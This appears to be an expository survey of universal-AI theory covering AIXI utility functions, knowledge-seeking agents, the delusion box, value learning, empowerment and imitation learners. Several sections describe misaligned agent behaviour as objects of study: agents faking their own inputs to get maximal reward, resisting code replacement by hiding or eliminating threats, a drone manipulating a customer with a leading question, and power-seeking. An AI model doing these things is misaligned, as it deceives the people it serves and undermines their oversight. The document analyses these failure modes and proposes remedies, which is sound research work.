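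2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

so action 1 is better.

If we interpret stopping as ignorance, the rewards continue after the prediction stops. The environment's lowest reward is 1, so the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. Action 2 always gave a reward of 2 before the stop, but the hypothesis no longer predicts that it will. The table shows the value, under each interpretation, of a history that stops after a given number of rewards.

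| Rewards before the stop | Probability | Utility if stopping is death | Utility if stopping is ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1 1/2 | 1 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1 3/4 | 1 7/8 |

After n rewards, the utility in the last column is 2 − 2^(−n). Multiplying each utility by its probability and adding the results for all n gives 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. We can check this one step at a time. The reward at step t is 2 with probability 2^(−t) and otherwise 1, for an average of 1 + 2^(−t). The weighted total is

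(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) + (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3

Wyeth and Hutter calculate the values 2/3 and 1 and note that the Choquet integral for action 2 is larger than 2/3. The integral is 4/3, which is large enough to reverse the ranking. The reversal makes sense because action 2 never yields less than action 1 on the ignorance reading.

If we subtract 1 from every reward, actions 1 and 2 give rewards of 0 and 1. On both readings, always choosing action 2 is then worth 1/3 and always choosing action 1 is worth 0. On the ignorance reading, both values have fallen by exactly 1, so the ranking is unchanged, but on the death reading it has flipped. The ignorance reading therefore avoids the strange dependence on the reward scale that Martin and colleagues found.

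### Choosing a reading

Wyeth considers the death reading strained. Many programs stop after histories that are simple to describe, and most of these histories have nothing to do with the agent's destruction. AIXI could also predict its own destruction without predicting the end of its percepts. It might expect blank observations from then on, or a world that continues but no longer responds to its actions.

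Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the ignorance reading doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to do so. A reader of Wyeth's essay replied that an agent can't steer events it can't predict, so those events will probably turn out worse than the ones it controls. This is a reasonable argument for expecting an average outcome instead of a good one, but the Choquet integral assumes the worst possible outcome.

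Another option is normalisation, which ignores the hypotheses that have stopped and scales up the rest. The probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375, and the expected utility in the earlier example rises to 1.75. According to Wyeth, the normalised universal prior can learn to predict certain parts of a partly adversarial sequence where the original fails. But normalisation makes the perilous environment look completely safe. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 2, which would be a serious mistake if stopping meant death.

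Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability, and *Announcing AIXI Labs* (2026), which introduced a safety laboratory focused on AIXI, lists normalisation as an open question. In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026), Wyeth proved that a program's successive guesses can converge to a mixture of all the computable hypotheses that never stop predicting. The result covers only sequence prediction, without actions, but a version for agents might avoid the problem because it would have no unfinished histories to interpret.

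### What a program can approximate

No computer can run AIXI, with or without rewards, but some of its quantities are easier to approximate than others. A number is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that rise towards it, even if nobody can tell how close they are. Under the universal prior, the probability that a history begins in a particular way is lower semicomputable, because one can run all the programs in parallel and add each program's weight when its output matches that beginning.

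The probability that a history stops at a particular point is harder to estimate. A program that has produced nothing for a million steps may be stuck or just slow. If it eventually produces another percept, the estimated probability of stopping must fall.

Wyeth and Hutter show that if u is continuous and lower semicomputable, then so is the highest Choquet value that any policy can achieve. On the death reading, this can fail if the designer gives unfinished histories utilities of their own, even when those utilities are easy to compute. It can also fail for ordinary discounted reward if some rewards are negative.

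The practical benefit of lower semicomputability is small. Existing results on approximating AIXI need only a weaker property, so lower semicomputability doesn't directly improve them, though it may help prove that AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited time and program length, converges. The ignorance reading also gives the designer less freedom, because the utility of an unfinished history must equal that of its worst continuation. Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis "exploratory and not very deep" and leave many questions open, including what happens with utility functions that are even harder to compute.

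### Who writes the utility function?

The definition takes u as given. In *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025), Wyeth says that writing down a utility function that is both safe and useful is probably not easy, and that the paper doesn't address this problem directly. In *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, Millidge (2023) argues that hand-coding a utility function is extremely difficult or impossible for nearly any complex real-world goal, so agents will have to use a learned one.

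Hibbard reached a similar conclusion in 2012, citing evidence from psychology that people can't accurately write down their own values. He drew an analogy with machine translation, which improved when programs learned from large samples of real language instead of following linguists' rules. But learning human values requires a powerful AI system, which is safe only if it has already learned those values.

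Hibbard's solution has two stages. In the first, an agent that can't act watches people and learns a model of the world that includes them, while many separate, less powerful systems talk to people and gather data. In the second, an agent that can act uses this model to predict how each person would rate a possible future on a scale from 0 to 1. Its utility function averages the ratings, with extra weight on improvements for people who are badly off. The ratings reflect people's present values, so the agent can't raise its score by changing what people want. They also come only from people who already exist, so the agent gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

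Even a learned utility function depends on someone deciding what counts as evidence. Suppose the examiner in the Two Coins Game privately wants either right guesses or wrong ones, and u counts the guesses that match this wish. A message on the screen that reads "guess right" would help only if the agent already believed that such messages reflect the examiner's wishes. The agent couldn't test that belief, for the same reason that it couldn't discover a hidden score. Putting a reward in the percept doesn't solve this problem if the agent's goal is to satisfy the examiner. AIXI avoids the problem only because its goal is the reward itself.

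A commenter on Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) objected that the framework assumes designers can give an agent any utility function, whereas a trained system may end up with a goal its developers did not intend. Wyeth agreed that this seems to be a major obstacle, and was sceptical of trying to give a system human values directly. Of the alternatives, Wyeth had most confidence in a system that does little damage while it repeatedly asks people to clarify its goals.

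## Agents that seek information and agents that deceive their own sensors

An agent can also calculate its utility from its own beliefs, so that nobody has to reward it or describe a goal to it. Orseau proposed such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). Orseau did not consider AIXI fully autonomous, because it needs a "teacher" whose rewards define its task. The journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (2014), adds that this arguably makes AIXI an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent.

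The knowledge-seeking agent's only built-in aim is to explore its world as well as it can. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) that it differs from AIXI only in its utility function.

### Surprise and information

That utility function has three versions. The first two use ξ(h), the probability the agent assigned in advance to the percepts in history h. This is the average of the probabilities those percepts have under each of the agent's hypotheses, weighted by its confidence in each hypothesis.

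- The square version has utility −ξ(h), so less probable histories are better.
- The Shannon version has utility −log₂ ξ(h), measured in bits. A history with probability 1/2 is worth 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 is worth 3.
- The information-gain version has a utility equal to the fall in the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Two equally likely hypotheses amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, and a single certain one to 0.

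The first two date from Orseau's 2011 paper. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) introduced the third, for environments with randomness.

Suppose an agent can either toss a coin that it knows to be fair or press a button on a device. The device always shows 0 or always shows 1, and the agent considers these two rules equally likely. For a single step, the square and Shannon versions give both options the same average utility, because either way the next observation is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. The options differ in utility when the agent plans two steps ahead. The table gives the average utility of each plan.

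| Plan | Square | Shannon | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, coin | −0.25 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Device, coin | −0.25 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Device, device | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The first press of the button settles which rule the device follows, so a second press is worthless to all three versions. Every coin toss is unpredictable, so a square or Shannon agent has no reason ever to stop tossing the coin and try the device. If each toss used two coins, these agents would strictly prefer tossing, since one toss would provide 2 bits and the device can never provide more than 1. The information-gain agent presses the button once, whatever the number of coins, and then has nothing left to learn from either option.

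An observation can be hard to predict because the agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, or because the true hypothesis is itself random. The first two versions count both kinds of unpredictability. The expected information gain subtracts the second kind:

expected gain = uncertainty about the observation − average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true hypothesis

For the coin this is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and for the device it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the device followed its rule only 90% of the time, the first press would give the agent about 0.53 bits, so noise reduces what the agent can learn but doesn't eliminate it.

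In deterministic environments, the subtracted term is always zero, so the Shannon and information-gain versions coincide, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes. Orseau designed the 2011 agent for such environments. In a 2013 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he conceded that in other environments it might get addicted to noise and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

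Hypotheses that stop making predictions cause a different problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with two equally likely hypotheses. After action α, one predicts the percept 0 and the other predicts 1, but each gives its prediction a probability of 0.1 and otherwise stops. After action β, both predict 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise stop. Only α can reveal which hypothesis is true. But if the agent averages −log₂ ξ without normalising the probabilities, α scores about 0.43 and β scores 0.5, so it chooses β and learns nothing. With normalisation, α scores 1 bit and β scores 0, so it chooses α.

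### What knowledge-seekers learn

A reward-seeker has to weigh exploring against collecting the rewards it already knows how to get. AIXI makes this trade-off by calculating expected reward. Because it gives future rewards less weight than present ones, it can stop exploring too early and may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. A knowledge-seeker doesn't face this trade-off because exploring is its only goal. According to Leike and Hutter, in any deterministic computable environment, the Shannon and information-gain agents both eventually perform as well as the best possible agent by their own standards. The information-gain agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

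A knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to a trap where nothing ever changes, because it would have nothing further to learn there. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent would look for such a trap if it aimed to predict its future correctly, because it would soon make perfect predictions there.

Seeking information can also help an agent that pursues reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, calculates how much information it could expect to gain. If this exceeds a threshold that falls over time, the agent seeks information for a while. Otherwise, it takes one step in pursuit of reward. With suitable discounting, the average gap between the agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in every computable environment, which is not true of AIXI.

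### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Orseau use the knowledge-seeker in a thought experiment about agents that can tamper with their own inputs. They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. Every observation passes through the box, which at first leaves it unchanged. With each action, the agent both acts in the world as usual and gives the box a program to run on the next observation. The agent isn't told about the box, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider the box's existence as likely as their argument needs. They compare four agents that differ only in what they value.

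The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose that, if the box exists, the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without using it. Even if trying to use a nonexistent box would earn 0 while acting normally would earn 1, using the box has the higher expected reward when the probability that it exists is above 1/(2 − 0.5), or two thirds. The agent can leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it still sees the world.

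The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. Its own utility function determines from observations alone whether it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. If the agent could reach the goal in five steps, and the box could display a convincing sequence of observations in two, real success would be worth 1/32 and the fake 1/4. The fake is therefore worth trying if the probability that the box can do this exceeds 1/8.

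The prediction-seeking agent gets a point for every observation it predicts correctly. The world is complicated, and the agent makes errors while it learns each pattern. It therefore sets the box to produce a simple sequence, such as endless zeros, and predicts that instead. Like the goal-seeker, it has to replace its observations to do this, so it no longer sees the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box. It wrote the program, so it already knows what the program will display and can't learn anything from it. While the box hides the world, the agent also misses observations it could have learned from. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, and suggest that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

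They offer arguments for these claims, not full proofs, and the argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version that already knows the true environment, in a deterministic setting. If the box could pass on random noise, the 2011 agent could use it as an endless source of surprise, and Orseau allowed that one could call this addiction to noise "self-delusion". The information-gain version removes that weakness. But resisting the box doesn't make an agent useful. A pure knowledge-seeker can't be assigned a task such as sorting mail, and it would run a dangerous experiment if the result were informative enough.

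In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, so an agent with a permanent supply of fake reward can still lose it. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the environment can replace the reward-seeker with a "simpleton" that always receives 0. The original agent gets 1 at every step for as long as its code survives, so its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent that aims only to survive. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker faces a dilemma, because it can't watch for danger without making prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also tries to stay intact, but survival alone doesn't achieve its aim.

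### Learning what to value

The goal-seeking agent shows that an agent can have its own utility function and still deceive itself. Legg and Hutter kept reward outside the agent so that it couldn't award itself the maximum, but an outside reward still has to pass through the agent's inputs. The box works on both the goal-seeking agent and the rewarded agent because each one's score depends only on its inputs.

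Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that an agent should learn its values from observations. *Value learners & wireheading* summarises the rule. The agent has a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it as its history grows. To evaluate an action, it considers every history that might follow and rates each one by the utility functions that would then seem likely:

value of an action = Σ(h) P(h | action) × Σ(U) P(U | h) × U(h)

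In the essay's example, a drone must bring someone a sandwich at home or at work. Suppose the drone initially considers both places equally likely to be the one the customer wants, and that deliveries succeed 90% of the time at work but only 50% of the time at home. If it asks a neutral question and follows the answer, its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. It could instead ask "At work, as usual?", and this customer always says yes to that question. If the drone believes every yes, it becomes certain that the customer wanted delivery at work, and its expected utility is 0.9. It therefore asks the leading question, even though half of such customers want the sandwich delivered at home.

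*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when agents that learn their values have this incentive to manipulate what they learn, and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. In the drone's case, a better learning rule would be enough. If the drone recognises that the customer would have said yes either way, the answer leaves the odds even, and the leading question is worth only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. More generally, if an agent treats the right utility function as a fact that its actions can't change, and updates its beliefs about that fact correctly, it can't gain by manufacturing evidence, as the drone would if it programmed a yes into its own delusion box.

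The same reasoning suggests a way to protect the goal-seeker. Its history contains both its observations and its commands to the box, so a utility function that depends on the whole history can discount success that the agent staged. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends Hibbard's version of this idea, in which the agent rates the state of the world as its model represents it. Displaying a picture of a finished task doesn't make the task more likely to be finished, so the agent gains nothing by doing it.

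This protection requires an accurate model. The same work accepts this, but replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. The reply is fair for gross errors, but a subtler error, such as failing to recognise that it controls some distant sensor, could leave the agent competent at almost everything while it pursued a false success. Moving the objective inside the agent therefore doesn't remove the problem on its own. Making utility depend on the world instead of on the inputs helps, but the agent's success then depends on how well it has learned about the world and, for Dewey's agent, about values.

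### An agent with no inputs or outputs

With the delusion box, the agent's reasoning still happens outside the environment it tampers with. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes that separation in two steps. First, it puts the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can read and change them directly, so there is no need for separate observations and actions. Second, it has the environment do the agent's computing, so the agent can't use more time or memory than the environment provides.

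What remains is a stretch of bits that changes over time. If bₜ stands for its contents at step t, the value of what has happened before step t is

V(b₁ … bₜ₋₁) = Σ(bₜ) ρ(bₜ | b₁ … bₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(b₁ … bₜ) + V(b₁ … bₜ)]

Here ρ is the designer's best model of how the world will change those bits, u is a utility function, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The designer chooses the initial bits b₁, up to some maximum length, that give the highest value. From then on, the world determines how the bits change, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or disappear.

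Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The designer chooses the initial state of the cells in a square region, and utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best initial state might need to include something that detects and avoids gliders, although nobody has specified any sensors or actions.

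The formalism has no reward signal, but it still needs a utility function, because nothing else would make one initial pattern better than another. Orseau and Ring point out that the best program need not represent that function. The utility is then an outside score, as it was for Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, and the agent has no reward channel to tamper with. A badly chosen utility function could still favour a program that reaches a high score in a way the designer didn't intend.

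A comment on *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* objects that if ρ is the universal prior, the designer has to write a program without knowing how the computer works, so probably no program would come meaningfully close to optimal. Orseau and Ring partly anticipate this by recommending that ρ include everything people know about the real world. That makes the problem meaningful, but the definition is then limited by how well the designer understands physics. Orseau told Muehlhauser that critics who find the framework too difficult should "blame the real world".

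### Influence as an aim

Empowerment, which Abel and colleagues used to measure how much an agent affects its environment, can also serve as an agent's goal. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) lists it among the drives that need no external reward and credits the idea to Klyubin and colleagues (2005). An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its choice of actions could carry about what happens next. An agent that can bring about any of four distinguishable outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, while an agent whose actions all have the same result has 0.

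Agents that seek empowerment can behave differently from agents that seek knowledge. A knowledge-seeker that finds a light switch tries it until it understands what the switch does, then loses interest. An empowerment-seeker has reason to stay near the switch, because there it can still choose between light and dark.

An agent that maximizes empowerment would also have reason to use the delusion box, at least if its empowerment measures influence over its own inputs. With sixteen possible observations, the box lets the agent choose which one it sees, giving it an empowerment of 4 bits per step, and no real environment could offer more. As with the goal-seeker, the remedy is to measure influence over the world instead, which again requires a model of the world.

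Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that universal agents already seek empowerment. They study Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Its predictions come from a mixture of policies, and Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the gap between this mixture and the best policy. They show that the gap also appears in a formula for variational empowerment, an approximation to empowerment that is easier to compute:

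variational empowerment = information between actions and outcomes − gap

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero, so they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment. They say an agent might seek power for its own sake as well as to secure future reward. In their example, two regions offer equal short-term reward, and an empowerment-seeker would prefer the one with more available actions.

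The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Closing the gap makes the approximation accurate but doesn't increase the first term, the agent's actual influence. An agent locked in the cell could learn to predict its own actions perfectly. Its gap would then be zero, and so would its variational empowerment, because the cell allows no more. Yet nothing in the calculation would make the agent look for a way out. In the original Self-AIXI, the penalty also has a weight of zero, so the term that Hayashi and Takahashi reinterpret doesn't affect the agent's choices. As they say, an agent given an explicit bonus for influence would seek power, but they haven't shown that AIXI has such a drive.

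### Reward under another name?

A sceptic might say that these agents have only renamed their reward. If an ordinary reward-maximiser received the information gain at each step as its reward, it would behave like a knowledge-seeker. This is mathematically correct, and Aslanides and colleagues treat reward and information gain as two choices of utility function in the same formula.

Still, the environment determines a reward signal, while information gain depends on the agent's prior beliefs. If one agent already knows which rule the device follows and another doesn't, pressing the button gives the first 0 bits and the second 1 bit, although both see the same thing. An environment could send the correct information gain as a reward only if it tracked the agent's beliefs.

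Sending the number would also give the agent no new information, since it can calculate its information gain from its history and initial beliefs. In the Two Coins Game with a secret goal, by contrast, hiding the reward made the goal impossible to discover. If the percept does include a conventional reward, a knowledge-seeker treats it as one more thing to predict, so it values a reward of −1 that settles a question more than a reward of +1 that it had predicted.

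The objection applies more strongly to some designs for such an agent. Suppose an engineer writes a separate module that measures information gain and trains a system to predict and maximise the module's output. That output is a reward signal, and a capable system might find it easier to corrupt the module than to learn about the world. An agent that evaluates each plan by calculating how much it would learn has no reason to corrupt the module, because it would learn very little by doing so.

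## Agents that learn by imitation

AIXI, its utility-based versions and the knowledge-seekers all choose actions by ranking possible futures. Ortega describes a universal agent that instead looks for patterns in everything that has happened so far and, when its turn comes to act, outputs what it predicts would come next. Rewards can appear among its observations, alongside demonstrations, instructions and error messages, but they have no special role in its definition.

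Ortega starts from the fact that people learn much of their behaviour from others. Children learn when to apologise and what counts as rude without receiving a score for each attempt. In a version of the paper for general readers, Ortega gives the example of someone learning to cook from a chef. Sometimes the chef does the next step while the learner watches, and sometimes the chef waits for the learner to do it. The learner finds out what works from how the food smells and browns, and from the chef's corrections.

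### Hypotheses that generate both sides

AIXI uses its hypotheses to predict percepts and chooses its actions by planning. Ortega's agent doesn't plan, so its actions must come from its hypotheses too. Each hypothesis is a program that can generate a whole transcript of the interaction, including the agent's actions. After a history h, hypothesis p gives probability p(a | h) to each action a, and then p(o | h, a) to each observation o. In the kitchen, one hypothesis might generate transcripts in which butter browns over a high flame and the cook then turns the flame down. The agent starts with all such computable hypotheses and gives more weight to shorter programs.

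The transcript is a single stream of symbols, and a rule called the gate decides who writes the next one. An unbroken run of symbols from the agent is one action, and an unbroken run from the world is one observation. An action can therefore be a single word or a long command to a software tool. The interaction works like this:

1. When the gate gives the world the turn, the agent observes what the world writes. It multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
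2. When the gate gives the agent the turn, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. It then draws an action from that hypothesis's action probabilities.
3. The agent adds its action to the history but leaves the weights as they were.

If w(p) is the current weight of hypothesis p, the two calculations are

new weight of p = w(p) × p(o | h, a) / Σ(q) w(q) × q(o | h, a)

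probability of action a = Σ(p) w(p) × p(a | h)

Nothing here requires a reward, a discount rate or a final step to plan towards.

Ortega developed the method from an earlier one, the Bayesian control rule, which also did not treat the agent's own actions as evidence. Researchers using that rule typically paired each model of the environment with the best policy for it under a stated objective, so an agent that learned about its environment also learned what to do. The new agent has no objective, so it has to learn the right actions another way.

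### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and make identical predictions about the world. The first chooses action a with probability 0.9, and the second chooses it with probability 0.1. The agent now picks a. If it treated its own choice as evidence, the weight of the first hypothesis would become

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

But the agent has observed nothing about the world, so the weight should stay at 0.5, which is what step 3 ensures.

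The mistake reinforces itself. With a weight of 0.9 on the first hypothesis, the agent would choose a again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and doing so would raise the weight to about 0.99. In the long run the agent would become almost certain of one of the two hypotheses, with each equally likely to be the one. Later observations could not correct the mistake, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything the agent will observe.

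Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. In their main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with even odds. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that don't show what the expert knew, and it correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know which box is right, so it opens one at random. If it then reasons as it did about the expert, it predicts the prize with certainty, though the real chance is 1/2.

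The solution comes from the theory of causation. The expert's choice is evidence because the location of the prize influenced it, but the location had no influence on the model's choice. The operator "do" marks an action that someone has set independently of its usual causes:

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". For example, a model that opens a box can learn from what is inside.

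The rule that applies can't be determined from the probabilities alone. If someone always put the prize in the chosen box after the choice was made, the choice would determine the prize's location and certainty would be justified. The problem also disappears if the model has access to what the expert knew, or if its observations contain enough information to identify the task.

Ortega and colleagues had language models in mind, and they open with an imagined conversation with a restaurant's chatbot. The chatbot says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked a moment later. A model that treats its own sentence as a fact about the menu makes the same mistake as the model with the boxes.

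AIXI avoids the problem because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to actions. The agent's factor therefore cancels out, as Suwandi (2026) notes in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* for mixtures of environments in general. Models of whole transcripts don't automatically avoid the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Joint AIXI, an agent that Wyeth and Hutter devised to illustrate what can go wrong. Joint AIXI predicts the world using a universal mixture over complete histories, including its own actions, and it fails to learn some adversarially chosen sequences.

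### A turn the agent can't foresee

If its own actions are not evidence, the agent has to learn how to act from the actions that appear in what the world writes. When the chef turns down the flame, the agent observes the kind of action it may soon have to take. Ortega calls this a third-party action, and it counts as evidence like any other observation. When the agent has to act, its action is compared with the counterfactual action, which is what the world would have written at that point if the gate had not given the agent the turn. In the kitchen, that is what the chef would have done next.

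Demonstrations teach the agent how to act only if the same rule governs the demonstrator's turns and the agent's. Suppose the chef always says "your turn" before handing over. Under one hypothesis, the chef's method continues after those words, and under another, something absurd follows. Both fit every demonstration equally well, because the chef never demonstrates anything after saying "your turn". The agent's earlier turns don't help distinguish them, because its own actions are not evidence.

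Ortega's solution is to hide from the agent whose turn it is. Whenever an action is due, the gate in effect flips a coin to decide who supplies it, and the agent must choose a continuation without knowing the result. The coin may be biased, and the bias may depend on what the agent has seen so far. But given that history, the result must be independent of what the world would write next.

### From demonstrations to a bound on mistakes

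Call each point where an action is due a slot, and let ρᵢ be the probability that the gate gives slot i to the agent. Let Dᵢ be any non-negative quantity that the history before the slot determines. Ortega's transfer lemma states that

E[sum of Dᵢ over the agent's slots] = E[sum of Dᵢ × ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) over the world's slots]

The two sides are equal in expectation because, given the history, slot i adds on average ρᵢDᵢ to the left side and (1 − ρᵢ) × Dᵢ × ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) = ρᵢDᵢ to the right. With a fair coin, the ratio ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) is 1, so the two totals have equal expectations. If the agent gets three slots in four, the ratio is 3.

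Now let Dᵢ measure how much worse the agent predicts the next action than the true rule does. Ortega uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

ln(true probability of the action / agent's probability of the action)

over the actions that the true rule might produce. If the true rule is certain of an action to which the agent gives probability 1/2, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

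The world's slots can only add up to so much. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the agent's mixture gives anything the world writes at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between the two can therefore never exceed ln(1/w), however long the interaction lasts. This limit covers everything the world writes, including its demonstrations. The transfer lemma then carries it over to the agent's own slots:

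expected total divergence on the agent's slots ≤ r × ln(1/w)

where r is an upper limit on ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ).

If the true rule always has one right action, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. An agent that gives the right action probability x misses it with probability 1 − x, which is never more than −ln x, the divergence for that slot. Suppose the gate flips a fair coin and the true world has a prior weight of 2^(−100). The agent will then miss at most

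1 × ln(2^100) = 100 ln 2 ≈ 69

actions in expectation, over an interaction that never ends. If the agent gets nine slots in ten, the limit rises to about 624.

The expected number of mistakes can be calculated exactly in a smaller case. Suppose the agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses, one in which the right action is always a and one in which it is always b. It guesses at even odds until the first demonstration shows which hypothesis is correct. If a fair coin decides who acts in each slot, the agent acts once on average before that demonstration, so it makes half a mistake on average, compared with the bound of ln 2, or about 0.69.

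If the true rule itself acts at random, no single action is right, but the agent's action probabilities can still be wrong. With the same prior weight and a fair coin, the agent gets the probability of some set of actions wrong by more than 0.1 in at most about 3,466 slots in expectation.

### Reward maximisation as a learned pattern

Ortega uses the bound to show that the agent can learn any computable rule from prompts to actions. The proof constructs a world that presents prompts and, after each one, either writes the answer or leaves the agent to give it. Every prompt recurs infinitely often, and if there are infinitely many prompts, new ones keep appearing. Since the agent makes only finitely many large errors, it must eventually answer new prompts correctly the first time it sees them, which it couldn't do by memorising old answers.

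Reward maximisation is one such rule. Suppose each prompt describes a version of the Two Coins Game, including the bias of the coins and the payments for right and wrong guesses, and the world's answer is the guess with the highest expected winnings. The agent will learn to make that guess, even in versions it has not seen before. It would then appear to an onlooker to be maximising reward, even if it had never won anything. In Ortega's more general example, the prompt describes a finite decision problem with hidden states, and the answer is the best controller for it. The observations can also include rewards, and the agent can learn a pattern in which past winnings affect the next action.

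The same agent can learn other rules for other prompts, such as obeying a safety constraint, choosing from a ranked list, writing a program that passes a test, or knowing when to apologise. It also learns which rule applies to which kind of prompt. If the demonstrations showed players losing on purpose whenever a child was at the table, the agent would learn to lose to children too. An ordinary reward maximiser would treat those demonstrations only as evidence about how to win. An imitator may learn to pursue rewards or to ignore them. One that ignores them completely would score 0 on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric measure.

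Ortega's guarantee answers the claim that purposeful behaviour has to be defined by reward, but it applies only to a strategy that the world already follows in its demonstrations. AIXI can discover a winning strategy that nobody has shown it, whereas an agent that learns by imitation needs someone or something else to work out the strategy first, possibly by using rewards.

### Conditions and limits

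Ortega names two ways learning from demonstrations can fail. One is selection bias, where the gate's choice depends on what the world would have written, even after accounting for everything the agent can see. For example, a chef might be able to see into a pan that the learner can't. The chef steps in to turn down the flame whenever the food is about to burn, and leaves the learner in charge whenever the right step is to carry on. Every demonstration shows the chef turning down the flame, so the learner will predict the demonstrations perfectly but be wrong on nearly all of its own turns.

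The other is a cue such as "your turn" that reveals who will act. The theorem no longer guarantees success here, though the prior still helps somewhat because it favors shorter hypotheses, and a hypothesis with one rule for both kinds of turn will often be shorter than one with two.

The result also depends on the limit r. If the chef demonstrates less and less often, the ratio ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ) can grow without limit, and the bound is then uninformative. This is a serious restriction when applying the result to a language model trained to predict the next token and then released, because demonstrations may stop at release. The true world must also follow a single computable rule, so that it is among the agent's hypotheses.

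Ortega states that the results do not show that the agent obtains the best possible reward or that it is safe. The bound counts departures from what the chef would have done, whatever their consequences. One of 69 expected mistakes could be pouring water on burning oil, which would matter far more than the other 68. The bound also does not show when the mistakes will happen, and it compares each action only with the right one for the agent's current situation, even if the kitchen is already on fire. The agent will also copy any bad habits the chef has.

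The agent also has no built-in drive to experiment. Two hypotheses may match on everything observed so far but differ on an action that nobody has tried, as in Murjani and Patel's maze. A knowledge-seeker would try that action, but Ortega's agent will do so only if one of its plausible hypotheses happens to suggest it.

Finally, no computer can run the agent. Every computable agent fails on some computable interaction. An agent can succeed on every hypothesis whose program is at most n bits long, but only if the length of its own program is at least roughly proportional to n. Ortega concludes that broader competence requires a larger agent, and adds that beyond a certain size, a fixed system of mathematics can't prove that an agent has such competence even when it does.

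### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) deals more directly with the danger of a single bad mistake. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts, as if a driving program got a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted an imitator for an environment that doesn't restart, where the program has only one car. The imitator's histories contain no reward, and its hypotheses describe only the demonstrator, so it doesn't need to predict the environment.

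At each step, the imitator either acts or asks the demonstrator to act. It decides as follows:

- It ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
- For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives.
- It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with whatever probability is left over.

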